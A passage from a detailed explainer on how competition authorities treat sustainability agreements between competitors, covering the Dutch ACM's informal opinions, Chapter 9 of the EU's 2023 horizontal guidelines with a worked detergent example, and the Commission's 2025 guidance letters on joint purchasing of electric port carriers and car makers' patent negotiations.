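The metal companies' agreement is similar. Under it, the companies investigate risks in their own supply chains, report on them publicly and plan how to deal with them. The ACM expected no negative effect on prices or quality. It also expected no negative effect on prices from collaboration between importers and processors of natural stone (*Collaboration in natural stone sector helps companies make production chain more sustainable*).

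### Clothing returns, ship data and thrift stores

In July 2026 the ACM cleared an experiment that directly involves pricing. The trade association Thuiswinkel.org wants to find out whether charging a fee for returns would reduce them. Dutch shoppers send back 25% of the clothes they buy, one of the highest rates in Europe, and many online stores let them do so for free. Three to five stores will take part, and some will introduce a fee and keep it unchanged for a set period.

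If competing stores agreed to start charging for returns, that would be close to price fixing. The study's design, which the ACM's *Informal guidance regarding study into return costs of online stores* (2026) describes in detail, keeps the stores from coordinating:

- Each store decides on the type and amount of its own fee, and the period can differ from store to store.
- Only Thuiswinkel.org and an independent research agency know which stores take part.
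- The stores never meet, and they see only their own results and combined figures.
- Together they are unlikely to have more than 20% of online clothing sales.

The approval covers only the study. The ACM warned Thuiswinkel.org that a trade association may not, in principle, recommend prices to its members, so it cannot publish the results and advise them all to charge €2. Any wider agreement would need results robust and representative enough to show that it was necessary and proportionate.

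Earlier that month the ACM had given an opinion on a plan from a foundation called Nederland Maritiem Land. The foundation wants shipbuilders, suppliers and shipping companies to exchange technical data in common formats, as part of a government-backed programme to build about 30 cleaner ships. At present they email drawings to each other and convert them by hand, and a length recorded as 100 may be in metres or centimetres. The participants have not yet written the rules for the exchange, so in its *Informal guidance regarding the Digital Collaboration program* (2026) the ACM concluded only that they could work out the plan without appreciably restricting competition, and told the foundation what to watch for.

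The ACM's main worry was that competitors would see each other's future prices or product plans. Under the proposed system, owners keep their data and label it as closed, partly visible or open to everyone. The ACM said this could make leaks more likely than email does, because a company that labels a file as open may not realise who can read it. It asked for technical safeguards, such as account security and logs, and for a transparent process that any affected company can join. It also said it is open to giving opinions on agreements that pursue resilience, such as security or less dependence on other countries, though it assessed this plan only on its environmental goals.

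The thrift stores' plan has a weaker link to the environment. Their trade association represents 65 members with about 250 stores and wants to negotiate standard contract terms with larger companies in the textile sector. The terms cover liability, reporting, the measurement of targets and early termination. The ACM reasoned in its *Informal guidance for BKN* (2026) that better contracts help thrift stores function well, that thrift stores keep textiles in use, and that this reduces environmental harm. On that reasoning, almost anything that helps a thrift store would count as a sustainability agreement. The competition analysis is more convincing. The terms do not affect price, quantity or quality, members can still agree on other terms, and nobody discusses the performance of individual stores.

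The sustainability label matters because it gives companies access to the ACM's advice. Hirst notes that the ACM was willing to give an opinion on the carbon storage plan only because it had a sustainability angle. This gives any group of competitors a reason to find a green side to their plan. Wolters Kluwer calls the ACM's use of the label "a bit of 'greenwashing' by the authorities", but is willing to forgive this if the label makes companies more comfortable about working together.

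### Fifteen opinions and no known refusal

| Year | Opinions | Who asked or took part |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | Energy network operators; Shell and TotalEnergies; garden centres |
| 2023 | 1 | Waste collectors |
| 2024 | 4 | Online stores; a coffee capsule recycling scheme; banks; asphalt producers |
| 2025 | 3 | Natural stone companies; clothing and textile companies; metal companies |
| 2026, to July | 4 | Brick manufacturers; thrift stores; the maritime sector; online clothing stores |

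Most of these appear in the list of assessments on the ACM's Policy Rule page. At least 14 of the 15 were favourable. The favourable ones often include points for attention, such as the warning about price recommendations, but these are closer to advice than to formal conditions.

The record shows what the ACM is willing to clear but little about what it would reject, so it doesn't establish that the ACM approves nearly everything. The 2021 draft provided for publication in consultation with the companies, and for the ACM to help them find solutions to any risks. A group told early on that its plan was illegal could change or drop it, and there might never be a letter to publish.

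It also provides almost no test of the ACM's most contested idea. The carbon storage plan did not need the additional argument about benefits to society, and neither did any of the seven opinions from 2025 and 2026, because the ACM expected no appreciable harm to buyers in those cases. The brick manufacturers' deposit scheme for reusable pallets even reduces costs, according to the ACM's *Brick manufacturers are allowed to jointly create a deposit fee system*. None of these agreements, unlike the detergent makers', makes a product noticeably more expensive for the sake of people who may not buy it.

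Wolters Kluwer made a similar point in 2023, judging that the cases up to then would most likely have been lawful without the ACM's special guidelines. Snoep did not expect more spectacular cases under the current rules. He said at a conference that sustainability agreements are a great idea in theory but hard to put into practice, and that many plans end early. He added that companies can at least no longer claim that competition law stopped them.

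## The sustainability chapter of the EU's 2023 horizontal guidelines

The Commission guidelines that the ACM now follows cover every kind of horizontal agreement, meaning an agreement between competitors, from joint research to joint selling. Chapter 9 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) deals with sustainability. The 2001 edition had a chapter on environmental standards, but the 2010 edition did not mention sustainability agreements, as Little, Berg and colleagues note in *The European Commission's new Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements* (2023). The current text has applied since 1 July 2023. The Official Journal of the European Union (2023) published it three weeks later, with the numbered paragraphs that lawyers cite.

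Companies can use the chapter as a series of checks, and many plans never reach the last one. A company first checks whether its plan affects competition at all. If it does, the company has to make sure that the plan is not a restriction by object, and can then try to meet the six conditions of the soft safe harbour for sustainability standards. If the plan doesn't meet them, the company has to examine its effects on competition more closely, and it needs the four exemption conditions only if those effects turn out to be harmful.

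### What counts as a sustainability objective

Paragraph 517 has the same broad definition as the ACM's Policy Rule, and the Chicken of Tomorrow would easily have met it. Its examples include fighting climate change, reducing pollution and food waste, upholding human rights, ensuring a living income, supporting resilient infrastructure and innovation, promoting healthy food and protecting animal welfare. The list ends with "etc.", and the Commission refers readers to the United Nations' 2030 Agenda, which has 17 goals and 169 targets.

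The Commission can be generous because companies can't escape the prohibition simply by referring to a sustainability objective (paragraph 521). A footnote qualifies this slightly, citing three judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a restriction may fall outside Article 101 if it is inherent in pursuing a legitimate objective and proportionate to it. The rest of the chapter does not build on these judgments.

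Sustainability agreements are not a separate legal category. If steelmakers jointly develop a furnace that uses less energy, their agreement is also a research agreement, so the chapter on research applies together with Chapter 9. If the two chapters conflict, the steelmakers may rely on whichever is more favourable to them (paragraphs 523 to 525).

The Commission also wants negative externalities such as pollution to be corrected primarily through public policy and regulation. Private agreements between companies may address what remains (paragraphs 519 and 520).

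### Agreements outside Article 101

An agreement that has no negative effect on price, quantity, quality, choice or innovation raises no competition concerns. The Commission gives four examples:

- **Compliance with binding treaties (paragraph 528).** Companies may agree to follow sufficiently precise rules in international treaties that a state has not fully implemented or enforced, such as bans on child labour or on logging certain tropical woods. The agreement must actually require the companies, their suppliers or their distributors to comply.
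- **Internal conduct (529).** Competitors may agree to remove single-use plastics from their offices, limit the temperature of their buildings or print fewer documents.
- **Databases (530).** They may collect general information about which suppliers pay living wages or use clean production methods, as long as nobody has to buy from some suppliers or avoid others. The companies should not reveal who their own current or future suppliers are.
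- **Awareness campaigns (531).** They may jointly tell customers about the environmental impact of what they buy, provided this does not become joint advertising of particular products.

Even with 80% of the market, the detergent makers could therefore run a campaign about polluted rivers, or compile a list of chemical suppliers that sell the cleaner substitute. But their plan changes what they sell and what it costs, so they have to continue to the next step.

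### When a green aim changes the analysis

Under paragraphs 533 and 534, a sustainability aim can help companies avoid having their agreement classified as a restriction by object. They have to substantiate that sustainability is the agreement's main object, and this must cast reasonable doubt on whether the agreement is harmful by its nature. If they succeed, the authority has to examine the agreement's actual or likely effects. The companies need solid evidence, since a footnote adds that the pursuit of the objective should not be uncertain. It also helps if they have a system to monitor compliance with the agreed standard.

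A green aim does not protect an agreement that disguises price fixing, the division of markets or customers, or limits on output or innovation. Paragraph 548 gives three more specific examples of restrictions by object.

Competitors may not agree on how to pass the cost of a sustainability standard on to their customers. That rules out the detergent makers' 20-cent surcharge, even if the substitute costs exactly 20 cents. They also may not put direct pressure on outsiders to stop selling products that fall short of the standard.

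They are also not allowed to agree to limit technical development to the legal minimum. Suppose the law requires detergent makers to remove half of the pollutant, and all four could remove 90% at little cost. If they agree to stop at half, none of them has to compete on cleanliness. The Commission cites its 2021 decision against car makers on this point.

This is a sensible distinction, though the reasonable doubt test leaves room for argument. A plan to drop a polluting ingredient deliberately reduces choice, but the Commission would presumably still examine its effects, because it does so for a similar agreement between washing machine makers in one of its examples.

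### The soft safe harbour

The chapter then covers sustainability standards, which the Commission considers the most common type of sustainability agreement. Competitors may agree to phase out a polluting product or process, use the same packaging so that it is easier to recycle, buy only sustainable inputs, or give animals more space (paragraph 538). They often create a label for products that meet the standard.

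An agreement that limits the companies' output of the products concerned does not count as a sustainability standard. Yet companies may agree to phase out a product, which reduces its output to zero. The most plausible reading is that competitors may agree on what they make but not on how much. The detergent makers, for example, may not agree on how many bottles to sell. The Dutch plan to close five coal plants would probably not have qualified, because it would have directly removed generating capacity from the market.

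A standard is unlikely to have appreciable negative effects on competition if it meets all six conditions in paragraph 549:

1. **An open process.** The companies must develop the standard transparently, and every competitor that is interested must be able to take part. The four detergent makers could not write it behind closed doors and then present it to the smaller brands.
2. **No obligation on outsiders.** Companies that do not want to join must remain free to sell products that are legal but below the standard. This also excludes indirect obligations.
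3. **A binding minimum.** The participants may bind each other to the standard, but each must remain free to do better.
4. **No unnecessary exchange of sensitive information.** The detergent makers may need to share test results for the substitute. They do not need each other's future prices.
5. **Access to the result.** Any company must be able to use the standard and its label on non-discriminatory terms, including companies that took no part in developing it and want to join later.
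6. **A limited effect on price and quality, or a limited market share.** Either the standard must not lead to a significant increase in price or a significant reduction in quality, or the participants must together have no more than 20% of any market that the standard affects.

The condition that allows a binding minimum matters most to companies that worry about free riding. If a standard had to be voluntary for its members, the fourth detergent maker could sign it and keep using the cheap ingredient. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (2023) calls the condition eye-catching and a step change.

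The Commission calls the safe harbour soft because it doesn't give complete protection. In a footnote, the Commission reserves the right for itself and national authorities to intervene, for instance if several standards in one market together cause a large price increase. A standard that doesn't meet every condition isn't presumed illegal (paragraph 552).

### Price or market share

The last condition is the hardest to meet for any standard that costs money. The Commission's worked examples show both ways of meeting it. In one, the makers of breakfast cereal, who together have 100% of the market, agree to reduce the empty space in their boxes. Packaging costs fall, and the retail price stays the same or drops by up to 0.5%. In another, fruit traders set up a fair trade label. The labelled fruit costs more, but the traders' market shares range from 12% for pineapples to 20% for mangoes.

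| Agreement | Market share | Effect on price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cereal boxes | 100% | No change, or a fall of up to 0.5% | Passes on price |
| Fair trade fruit label | 12% to 20% | Labelled fruit costs more | Passes on market share |
| Detergent without the pollutant | 80% | Up about 5% | Probably fails both tests |

Paragraph 549 sets no percentage above which a price increase is significant. The threshold depends on the product and the market. The detergent makers' increase of 20 cents on a €4 bottle is 5%, and they could not safely assume that an authority would consider it insignificant.

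In a third example, the Commission shows how a standard can be expensive for producers but barely noticeable to buyers. Clothing brands and retailers with 85% of EU sales agree to buy only from factories that pay a minimum wage, which raises wages in those factories by 20%. Wages are about 30% of the local cost of making a cotton shirt, so the factory's price rises by at most 0.2 × 30%, or 6%. The brands and retailers then add a margin of 200 to 300% for transport, distribution and other costs. A shirt that left the factory at €10 and sold for €30 to €40 therefore costs at most 60 cents more, or 1.5 to 2% of its price in Europe. Surveys in the example find a price change between −0.5% and +0.8%, statistically no different from zero. The Commission concludes that the agreement is unlikely to have appreciable negative effects.

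The market share test is of limited use because it counts everything the participants sell in the market, not just the products covered by the standard. A large company with a small green range therefore brings in its whole share. The requirement to let others join can also push the participants over the limit. The mango traders already have a combined share of 20%, so if one more trader adopted the label, they would have to rely on the price test, which they may well fail.

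A standard covering less than 20% of the market can't do much about free riding, because companies outside it can go on selling the cheaper product. The Commission acknowledges this later in the chapter, warning that two out of ten washing machine makers are unlikely to achieve much by giving up their polluting models (paragraph 586). An agreement large enough to change an industry will usually have to meet the condition on price instead of the one on market share.

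Outside the safe harbour, companies assess the effects of their standard individually (paragraphs 554 and 555). They look at their market power, how far the agreement limits their freedom to decide for themselves, and whether outsiders can join. A label with a large market share may still be harmless if participants can also sell products without it, because buyers can then choose between the two. The detergent makers want to abandon the old ingredient completely, so they can't make this argument.

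### Showing that the agreement is necessary

A standard that restricts competition must meet all four exemption conditions, and the companies have to prove that it does. Two of the conditions are relatively easy for a well-prepared green agreement to meet.

The benefits must be objective, concrete and verifiable (paragraph 559). In the Commission's example, companies that claim to reduce water pollution must explain exactly how the agreement does so and estimate by how much. An agreement that covers a whole industry can still meet the requirement for remaining competition if the companies compete vigorously on at least one important aspect, such as price (paragraph 593). Paragraph 595 describes the detergent case almost exactly. Competitors who stop using a polluting ingredient do not eliminate competition if they still compete on the price or quality of the product.

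Indispensability is harder to establish. The Commission considers it before the fair share for consumers, because the effects of an unnecessary restriction should not count. It starts from the view that companies should decide individually how to be sustainable, and that the market will reward them if consumers care (562). But it accepts several reasons why an agreement may still be necessary.

Consumers may misjudge their own interests. They may think a smaller package contains less, or notice a higher purchase price more than the later savings (563). An agreement may also reach a goal faster or at a lower cost, or give a label enough scale to cover its fixed costs.

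The Commission also recognises the first-mover disadvantage, but describes it narrowly (566). In its example, a company pays to teach consumers about a sustainable product, and competitors then launch their own versions without that expense. An agreement may be necessary "in an initial phase" in such a case. The detergent makers face a different problem, since rivals who didn't change would undercut them. They can probably rely on a broader sentence in the same paragraph, about sustainability benefits that the market does not deliver because of negative externalities.

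Existing laws limit these arguments. If the law already requires each company to do something, an agreement to do it together is not indispensable (564). The companies can still agree on a substantially higher standard than the law requires, or on a faster or cheaper way to meet the legal goal, if the law allows one (565). For companies in the EU's emissions trading system, the Commission applies the waterbed argument from the coal plants case and finds no net reduction in emissions unless the number of allowances also falls.

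### Three kinds of benefit to buyers

According to paragraph 569, consumers receive a fair share if the overall effect on them is at least neutral. Consumers here include all direct and indirect customers for the product, from wholesalers to households. The companies may use three kinds of benefit, separately or in combination, to show that these customers are no worse off.

**Individual use value** comes from using the product (571 to 574). Vegetables grown with organic fertiliser may taste better, and durable materials may make a product last longer. Lower prices count too. The Commission mentions concentrated detergent in smaller bottles, which costs less to package, transport and store.

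**Individual non-use value** is the satisfaction of buying something that does less harm to others (575 to 581). Some people choose a washing liquid because it pollutes water less, even though it cleans no better. Companies can try to measure this value by surveying how much people would pay for it. The Commission warns that answers may overstate or understate people's real preferences, so it asks for surveys that provide context and take account of social norms and of what respondents expect others to do. The ACM's chicken survey measured the influence of other people's purchases. The Commission also says companies should avoid projecting their own preferences onto their customers.

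**Collective benefits** reach a wider part of society, whether or not buyers value them (582 to 589). If consumers won't pay more for a product made with a clean but expensive technology, competitors may have to agree to phase out the dirty one, which gives everybody cleaner air. This kind of benefit comes closest to the reason most green agreements exist. The Commission counts it only to the extent that it reaches the product's buyers.

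### The overlap between those who benefit and those who buy

The rule comes from cases about related markets. An authority normally weighs an agreement's benefits and harms within one market, but the EU courts have allowed benefits in another market to count if substantially the same group of consumers is affected in both. The Commission applies this by analogy to society at large.

The chapter illustrates the rule with fuel and cotton (585). Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the air, so they share in the benefit. Europeans who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton do not live where the cotton grows, so they get none of the cleaner soil and water there. Those benefits count only as non-use value, that is, if shoppers are willing to pay extra for them.

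Companies must describe the benefits and provide evidence for them, define who receives them, and show that the buyers substantially overlap with this group or form part of it (587). They must also show that the buyers' share of the collective benefits, plus any use and non-use value, outweighs the harm the buyers suffer (587).

Whether the detergent agreement passes depends on where the buyers live. Assume that 4 million people live along the polluted rivers and that cleaner water is worth €5 a year to each of them, which gives the €20 million total. Consider two scenarios with the same number of bottles and the same extra 20 cents. In the first, people along the rivers buy the same detergents as everyone else, and 3 million of them use the four brands. In the second, a cheap local brand outside the agreement dominates the river region, and only 1 million people there use the four brands.

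| | Large overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
| People who benefit | 4 million | 4 million |
| Of these, buyers of the four brands | 3 million | 1 million |
| Buyers' share of the benefit | €15 million | €5 million |
| Extra cost to all buyers | €7.6 million | €7.6 million |
| Net effect on buyers | +€7.4 million | −€2.6 million |
| Fair share for consumers? | Yes | No |

The break-even point is 1.52 million buyers along the rivers, or 38% of those who benefit. The rivers become cleaner by the same amount in both versions, and society as a whole gains €12.4 million after the extra cost.

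Even with a large overlap, buyers who live far from the rivers pay 20 cents more a bottle and get nothing back, but the Commission looks at buyers as a group. The makers can also combine different kinds of benefit. With a small overlap they are €2.6 million short, which is just under 7 cents on each of the 38 million bottles. If a good survey showed that buyers would pay 7 cents more on average to spare other people's rivers, the agreement would pass. The makers would have to avoid counting the same benefit twice for buyers who live along the rivers.

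It is less clear whether substantial overlap is a separate requirement or only a step in the calculation. Suppose the benefit were €400 million and only 5% of it went to buyers. They would receive €20 million in return for their €7.6 million, but 5% hardly sounds like a substantial overlap. Since the buyers need only "form part of" the group that benefits, the agreement should pass. But according to a footnote, substantial overlap is less likely when the benefits are spread across a large section of society, which suggests it might not.

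Proving the benefits is also difficult. The Commission gives particular weight to reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations. If no figures are available, it accepts other evidence of a clearly identifiable and more than marginal positive effect on buyers. It admits there is little experience with measuring collective benefits, and promises more guidance once it has dealt with enough cases (589). Later benefits count for less, because companies have to discount them and make up for the harm in the meantime (591).

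### The washing machine decision

The Commission had one well-known precedent. In October 1997 the association of European appliance makers, CECED, notified it of an agreement between nearly all manufacturers and importers of washing machines. They agreed to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient machines, in classes D to G of the EU's energy label, as Agence Europe's *Commission authorises agreement between European producers and importers of washing machines* (2000) reported. The Commission still granted exemptions to individual agreements at the time, and it exempted this one until the agreement expired at the end of 2001.

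Lawyers often date the decision to 1999 because the official title of the European Commission's *2000/475/EC* (2000) refers to 24 January 1999. That is apparently a mistake, since the European Economic and Social Committee (2004) dates the decision to 24 January 2000 and the Commission announced it in February 2000.

Example 5 in the 2023 guidelines closely resembles this case but uses different figures. All the makers of washing machines agree to phase out classes F to H within two years. These machines account for 35% of sales, and people who would have bought one now pay at least €40 to €70 more. Advertising campaigns had failed to change what people bought, because consumers found it hard to weigh a higher purchase price against lower bills later.

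The average buyer recovers the extra cost within one to two years through lower electricity and water bills, and nearly everyone does so within four. The machines last at least five years. A buyer who recovers an extra €60 in two years saves €30 a year, or €150 over five years, for a net gain of €90 before discounting. The Commission also counts the collective benefits of lower water and electricity use, since buyers of washing machines make up the overwhelming majority of the population. It concludes that the agreement restricts competition but is likely to meet the exemption conditions.

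The example is persuasive, but it is an easy case, because buyers already gain from their lower bills. The other four examples are easy cases too. None of the five depends on collective benefits, so companies with a plan like the detergent makers' have no worked example to follow.

The Commission was more generous in 2000. It estimated the benefits to society at more than seven times the extra purchase cost, and reasoned that consumers would have received a fair share even if individual buyers had gained nothing. In 2023 it kept the outcome of the decision but not this reasoning. It also became stricter about lower emissions from power stations, the benefit it had emphasised most in 2000. The emissions trading system started in 2005, and the reduction in pollution in Example 5 counts only to the extent that this system and other rules do not already address it.

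### Whether benefits outside the market count for too little

In *Baby steps*, the law firm Linklaters welcomes the chapter but argues that the Commission could do more. Crowell & Moring warn that companies may struggle to justify a restrictive agreement if its benefits do not go directly to their own customers. Colangelo (2024) is less critical, concluding that the Commission kept its traditional position while accepting broader kinds of benefit and retaining some flexibility.

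The criticism is strongest for climate change. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a company emits it, so the benefits of avoiding it are spread over the whole world. If all 8 billion people benefited equally, and all 450 million people in the EU bought the product, buyers would receive less than 6% of the benefit. For the agreement to qualify on collective benefits alone, the total benefit would have to be about 18 times the extra cost, and more if only some Europeans bought the product. The cotton example has a similar result, because the people who suffer most from the pollution live outside the market, and the harm to them counts only as far as European shoppers care about it.

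The Commission bases its position mainly on the law. In its guidelines, it has since 2004 interpreted the "fair share" for consumers in Article 101(3) as full compensation for buyers. It also regards externalities as primarily a matter for governments, which can tax or ban pollution. Linklaters suggests a more practical motive: the Commission feared opening the floodgates, so it resisted pressure to relax the rules as far as the Dutch and British authorities had.

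The legal argument is weaker than the Commission suggests. The treaty requires a "fair share", not full compensation, and the Commission itself took a wider view in the washing machine decision. The concern about governments, which Don also raised over the coal plants, is more serious. A government ban on the detergent ingredient would cost buyers the same €7.6 million a year as the makers' agreement, but voters could hold the government responsible.

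Companies remain liable under Article 101 if a ministry merely supports their agreement or makes it easier to conclude. They escape liability only if public authorities require the agreement or reinforce its effect (paragraphs 597 and 598). The signed national accord that backed the Dutch power companies would not have protected them under these rules.

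## The European Commission's 2025 letters to port operators and car makers

On 9 July 2025 the Commission used the 2022 version of its notice on informal guidance for the first time. It gave favourable answers to a port operator that wanted to buy electric vehicles jointly with its competitors, and to a group of car makers that wanted to negotiate patent licences together. The Commission did not have to decide in either case how much weight to give to benefits outside the market, because it did not expect the agreements to harm competition.

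### The unused 2004 notice and the pandemic letters

Before 2004 the Commission closed many notified cases with a comfort letter, an informal statement that it saw no reason to act. After self-assessment replaced notification, it announced that there was "no place any more" for such letters, according to Bristows' *European Commission resurrects comfort letters to combat COVID-19*. In 2004 it adopted a notice that allowed guidance on new legal questions, but on strict conditions. The Commission explained in its May 2022 call for evidence, *Anti-competitive agreements and abuse of a dominant market position*, that it had kept the conditions narrow so that notification would not return in practice. The European Commission (2009) reported that companies had made "very few approaches". The Commission never used the notice, which PYMNTS attributes to the strict criteria.

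The two letters from the COVID-19 pandemic had a different basis, a temporary framework that the Commission adopted on 8 April 2020. On the same day it wrote to Medicines for Europe, a trade association that had sent its request two days earlier. Hospitals risked running out of sedatives, strong painkillers and other drugs for patients on ventilators. Manufacturers wanted to work together to forecast demand, compare their stocks and capacity, and decide which factory should switch to which medicine, so that they did not all make the same few medicines. Allocating production among competitors in this way would normally be close to a restriction by object.

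The European Commission's *Comfort letter* (2020) allowed the cooperation under several conditions. Any manufacturer could join, the companies had to keep minutes, and confidential data had to go through the association or a third party, which would pass on only combined figures. The cooperation had to end once the risk of shortages had passed. The letter did not cover discussions of prices, and it required the companies not to raise prices by more than their costs justified.

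The second letter came in March 2021, although A&L Goodbody dates both letters to 2020. It concerned an online event where more than 300 companies could meet in 20-minute slots to find partners for making vaccines. The European Commission's *Comfort letter* (2021) required direct competitors to record the topics they discussed and barred them from sharing confidential information about competing products. If they thought they needed to share such information, they had to contact the Commission at least 24 hours beforehand.

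In both cases the Commission cleared cooperation it had helped bring about. Its health department had asked the medicine makers to talk to each other, and the Commission hosted the vaccine event. The letters show that it could answer within days when it wanted the result, but they are little evidence of how it would treat competitors who proposed their own idea.

### Who can ask since 2022, and about what

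By the time the Commission proposed to revise the notice, the ACM had begun to give opinions on sustainability plans. *Public consultation on the Update of the Informal Guidance Notice* (2022), the ACM's response of 21 June, described the need for such guidance. According to its own summary of the response, the ACM called on the Commission to make the conditions "less rigid".

The Commission adopted the new notice on 3 October 2022 and withdrew the pandemic framework the same day (IEU Monitoring, 2022). The conditions for getting a letter are somewhat looser than under the 2004 notice. The Commission would then write a letter only if it needed no further facts, but it may now ask the applicants for more information and, in exceptional cases, ask others too. It can also consider whether a plan serves its priorities, which should help green agreements.

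A request still has to meet two requirements. The question must be novel or unresolved, meaning that EU case law, published guidance and earlier letters do not answer it clearly enough. A public answer must also add legal certainty. Here the European Commission looks at one or more of four factors:

- the economic importance of the products, especially to consumers;
- whether the plan's objectives fit the Commission's priorities or the interest of the EU;
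- the size of the investments linked to the plan;
- how widely companies in the EU use similar agreements, or might come to use them.

Only companies or associations of companies that have made the agreement, or intend to, may apply. In the UK, an environmental group can also ask about somebody else's plan. Applicants must do much of the legal work themselves, explaining why their question is new, why a public answer would be useful and what they think the answer is. They can talk to officials in confidence before they apply. The Commission normally refuses if a similar question is before the Court of Justice, or if a court or competition authority is already dealing with the agreement. It sets itself no deadline beyond a "reasonable time".

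The detergent makers would have a mixed case. The guidelines do not make clear whether buyers must overlap substantially with the people who benefit, so that question could well count as unresolved. The makers would probably also want to know whether their study of the rivers is good enough, but the Commission could decline to answer because that is a question of evidence. They also sell in only one country, and the Commission notes in a footnote that national authorities can still give guidance, particularly on practices found mainly in one member state.

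Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The revised informal guidance regime brings little to the table if any* (2022) described the changes as mostly cosmetic and noted that meeting the conditions only entitles companies to apply. The criticism looks a little too harsh after the 2025 letters, but the Commission took almost three years to issue them. According to De Brauw, companies seem to have submitted no sustainability plans for review during that time.

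### The promise not to fine

The Commission offers an assurance against fines comparable to the ACM's, but with several limits. In point 25 of the notice, it states that "in principle" it "will not impose any fines on applicant(s)" for what they do while "relying in good faith" on its letter, although it writes in point 23 that its letters "do not create any rights or obligations" for anyone. Slaughter and May also read point 25 as a commitment not to fine.

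The letter applies only if the facts given to the Commission are correct and remain so. If the detergent makers tell the Commission that prices will rise by 20 cents but prices rise by 50, the letter no longer has any effect. The makers also cannot claim good faith if the facts were correct at first but have since changed materially.

Companies may ask about an agreement that is already running, but the assurance does not cover their conduct before they received the letter, because they could not yet have relied on it. In asking, they also describe that conduct to the authority that could punish it. They can withdraw the request at any time, but the Commission keeps the information and may use it to start an investigation.

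The wording also covers only applicants. This could be a problem when one company submits an agreement that several others join, as in the ports case. The other participants might argue that the Commission knew about them and approved the whole plan, but the notice contains no promise to them.

In one footnote, the Commission says it need not modify or revoke a letter before investigating the agreement and fining the applicants, which is harder to reconcile with the assurance. The most sensible reading is that this applies to applicants who have lost the protection, for example by giving false information. But this is not explicit in the notice, and the words "in principle" leave the Commission some room to make other exceptions. A company that gave accurate facts and followed its letter would still have a strong argument against a fine.

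### Electric carriers for container ports

Straddle carriers and shuttle carriers are tall vehicles that pick up containers and move them around a port terminal. Most in Europe run on diesel. Battery-electric models cost more to buy, and a vehicle from one manufacturer may not work with another's charging equipment, so an operator may be tied to one supplier for years.

In December 2024, APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk group, brought the Commission a plan for several competing operators to buy electric carriers together and agree on minimum technical specifications for them. Industrial News' *European Commission issues guidance on joint purchasing and technical specifications* lists three ways this would reduce costs: the operators could pool part of their future demand, manufacturers could predict their orders better, and different suppliers' charging equipment would be more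 compatible.

Joint buying is common and often harmless, but it can restrict competition. Buyers with a large share of demand can push suppliers' prices so low that the suppliers stop investing. If the buyers also compete with each other, as port operators do, shared purchases make their costs more alike and give them a reason to discuss their plans. The Commission treats joint buying differently from a buyer cartel, in which companies appear to negotiate separately but secretly coordinate. In 2025 it fined car makers and their industry association about €458 million for conduct that included such a cartel over what they paid for recycling old cars.

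The Commission concluded that the ports agreement raised no concerns under Article 101 if it included certain safeguards, three of which address these risks.

Operators must remain free to buy carriers on their own. A manufacturer that loses the joint order can then still sell to individual terminals, and an operator can choose a different vehicle. Without this freedom, a manufacturer that could not meet the technical specifications would risk losing all the operators as customers at once.

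According to De Brauw, the operators may pool only a limited volume of their orders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they need 500 electric carriers over the next few years and may pool orders for only 200. Manufacturers would compete for one large order, which might justify a new production line, and then for the other 300 carriers one terminal at a time. The operators would have considerable bargaining power over the pooled order but much less over the rest.

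The operators may share only the sensitive information that the joint purchase strictly requires. They need to know how many carriers to order together, but a terminal's complete purchasing plan could also reveal where it intends to expand. An operator that orders 30 extra carriers, for example, presumably expects more ships.

The Commission published the letter, with business secrets removed, on 3 September 2025, according to MLex's *Port operators see EU publish text of guidance on joint purchasing plan* (2025). The response came less than seven months after the request, which A&L Goodbody considers reasonably prompt, and the firm thinks it might encourage other companies to apply.

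They also note that the Commission was applying its 2023 guidelines to a sustainability agreement for the first time. It was an easy first case, because the operators planned to make the green option cheaper and the Commission's announcement does not mention any promise to stop buying diesel carriers. The detergent makers could do something similar by buying the cleaner substitute together. If that lowered the extra cost from 20 cents a bottle to 12, a maker that switched alone would still lose money, though less, and the others could keep using the polluting ingredient. Joint buying can therefore reduce the first-mover disadvantage, but it removes it only if the clean product becomes as cheap as the dirty one.

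The Commission found no restriction that needed to be justified, so it did not have to apply the four exemption conditions. The letter therefore adds nothing on how to measure collective benefits, on which the Commission had promised more guidance in 2023.

### Joint patent negotiations by car makers

The other letter concerns standard-essential patents, which cover technology that a product must use to follow a technical standard such as 4G or WiFi. Companies that make connected cars therefore need licences for them. BMW, Mercedes, Volkswagen and the industrial group thyssenkrupp want to negotiate these licences together as the Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group. Germany's competition authority had already said in June 2024 that it would tolerate the group (Noerr, *Update on licensing negotiation groups*, 2025).

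The Commission compared the plan to joint buying but considered it novel, because the companies would be negotiating for intellectual property instead of goods or services. It thought harm to competition unlikely, mainly because many other industries use the same technology, so the members would probably not account for more than 15% of total demand for the patents concerned. Their share would be larger if the market were defined to include only demand from car makers. But the Commission also relied on the plan's terms, which let patent holders refuse to negotiate with the group, let other car makers and parts suppliers join, and limit the information members exchange to what the negotiations require.

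Patent holders and the managers of patent pools, which license many owners' patents as a package, doubt that the group is needed. ip fray's *EU Commission issues comfort letter to Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group* explains that most of the car industry already has licences through the Avanci pool, so there is hardly any litigation over these patents. That would be a serious objection under the indispensability condition, but the Commission did not apply that condition because it did not expect the group to restrict competition. The publication also calls the letter an example of policy-driven non-enforcement.

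The plan has only a distant link to sustainability. Easier licensing should encourage digital technology in cars, which may lead to innovations that save energy. The distant link matters less here than it would at the ACM, where the thrift stores needed an environmental aim to get an opinion, because the Commission's notice covers any novel question of competition law.

### The separate procedure for farming

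Agricultural producers can use a more formal procedure under the farming exemption, Article 210a of the EU regulation on agricultural markets. The Commission adopted guidelines for the exemption on 7 December 2023, as Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes new guidelines for parties to sustainability agreements in agriculture* reported. Processors, wholesalers and retailers may join a sustainability agreement under the exemption, but at least one party must be a producer.

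| | Guidance letter | Farming opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Companies in any industry that are parties to the agreement | Producers of agricultural products |
| Does the question have to be novel? | Yes | No |
| Deadline for the Commission | None | Four months |
| Agreements that raise prices | Must meet all four exemption conditions if they restrict competition | Allowed if indispensable to a standard above the legal minimum |

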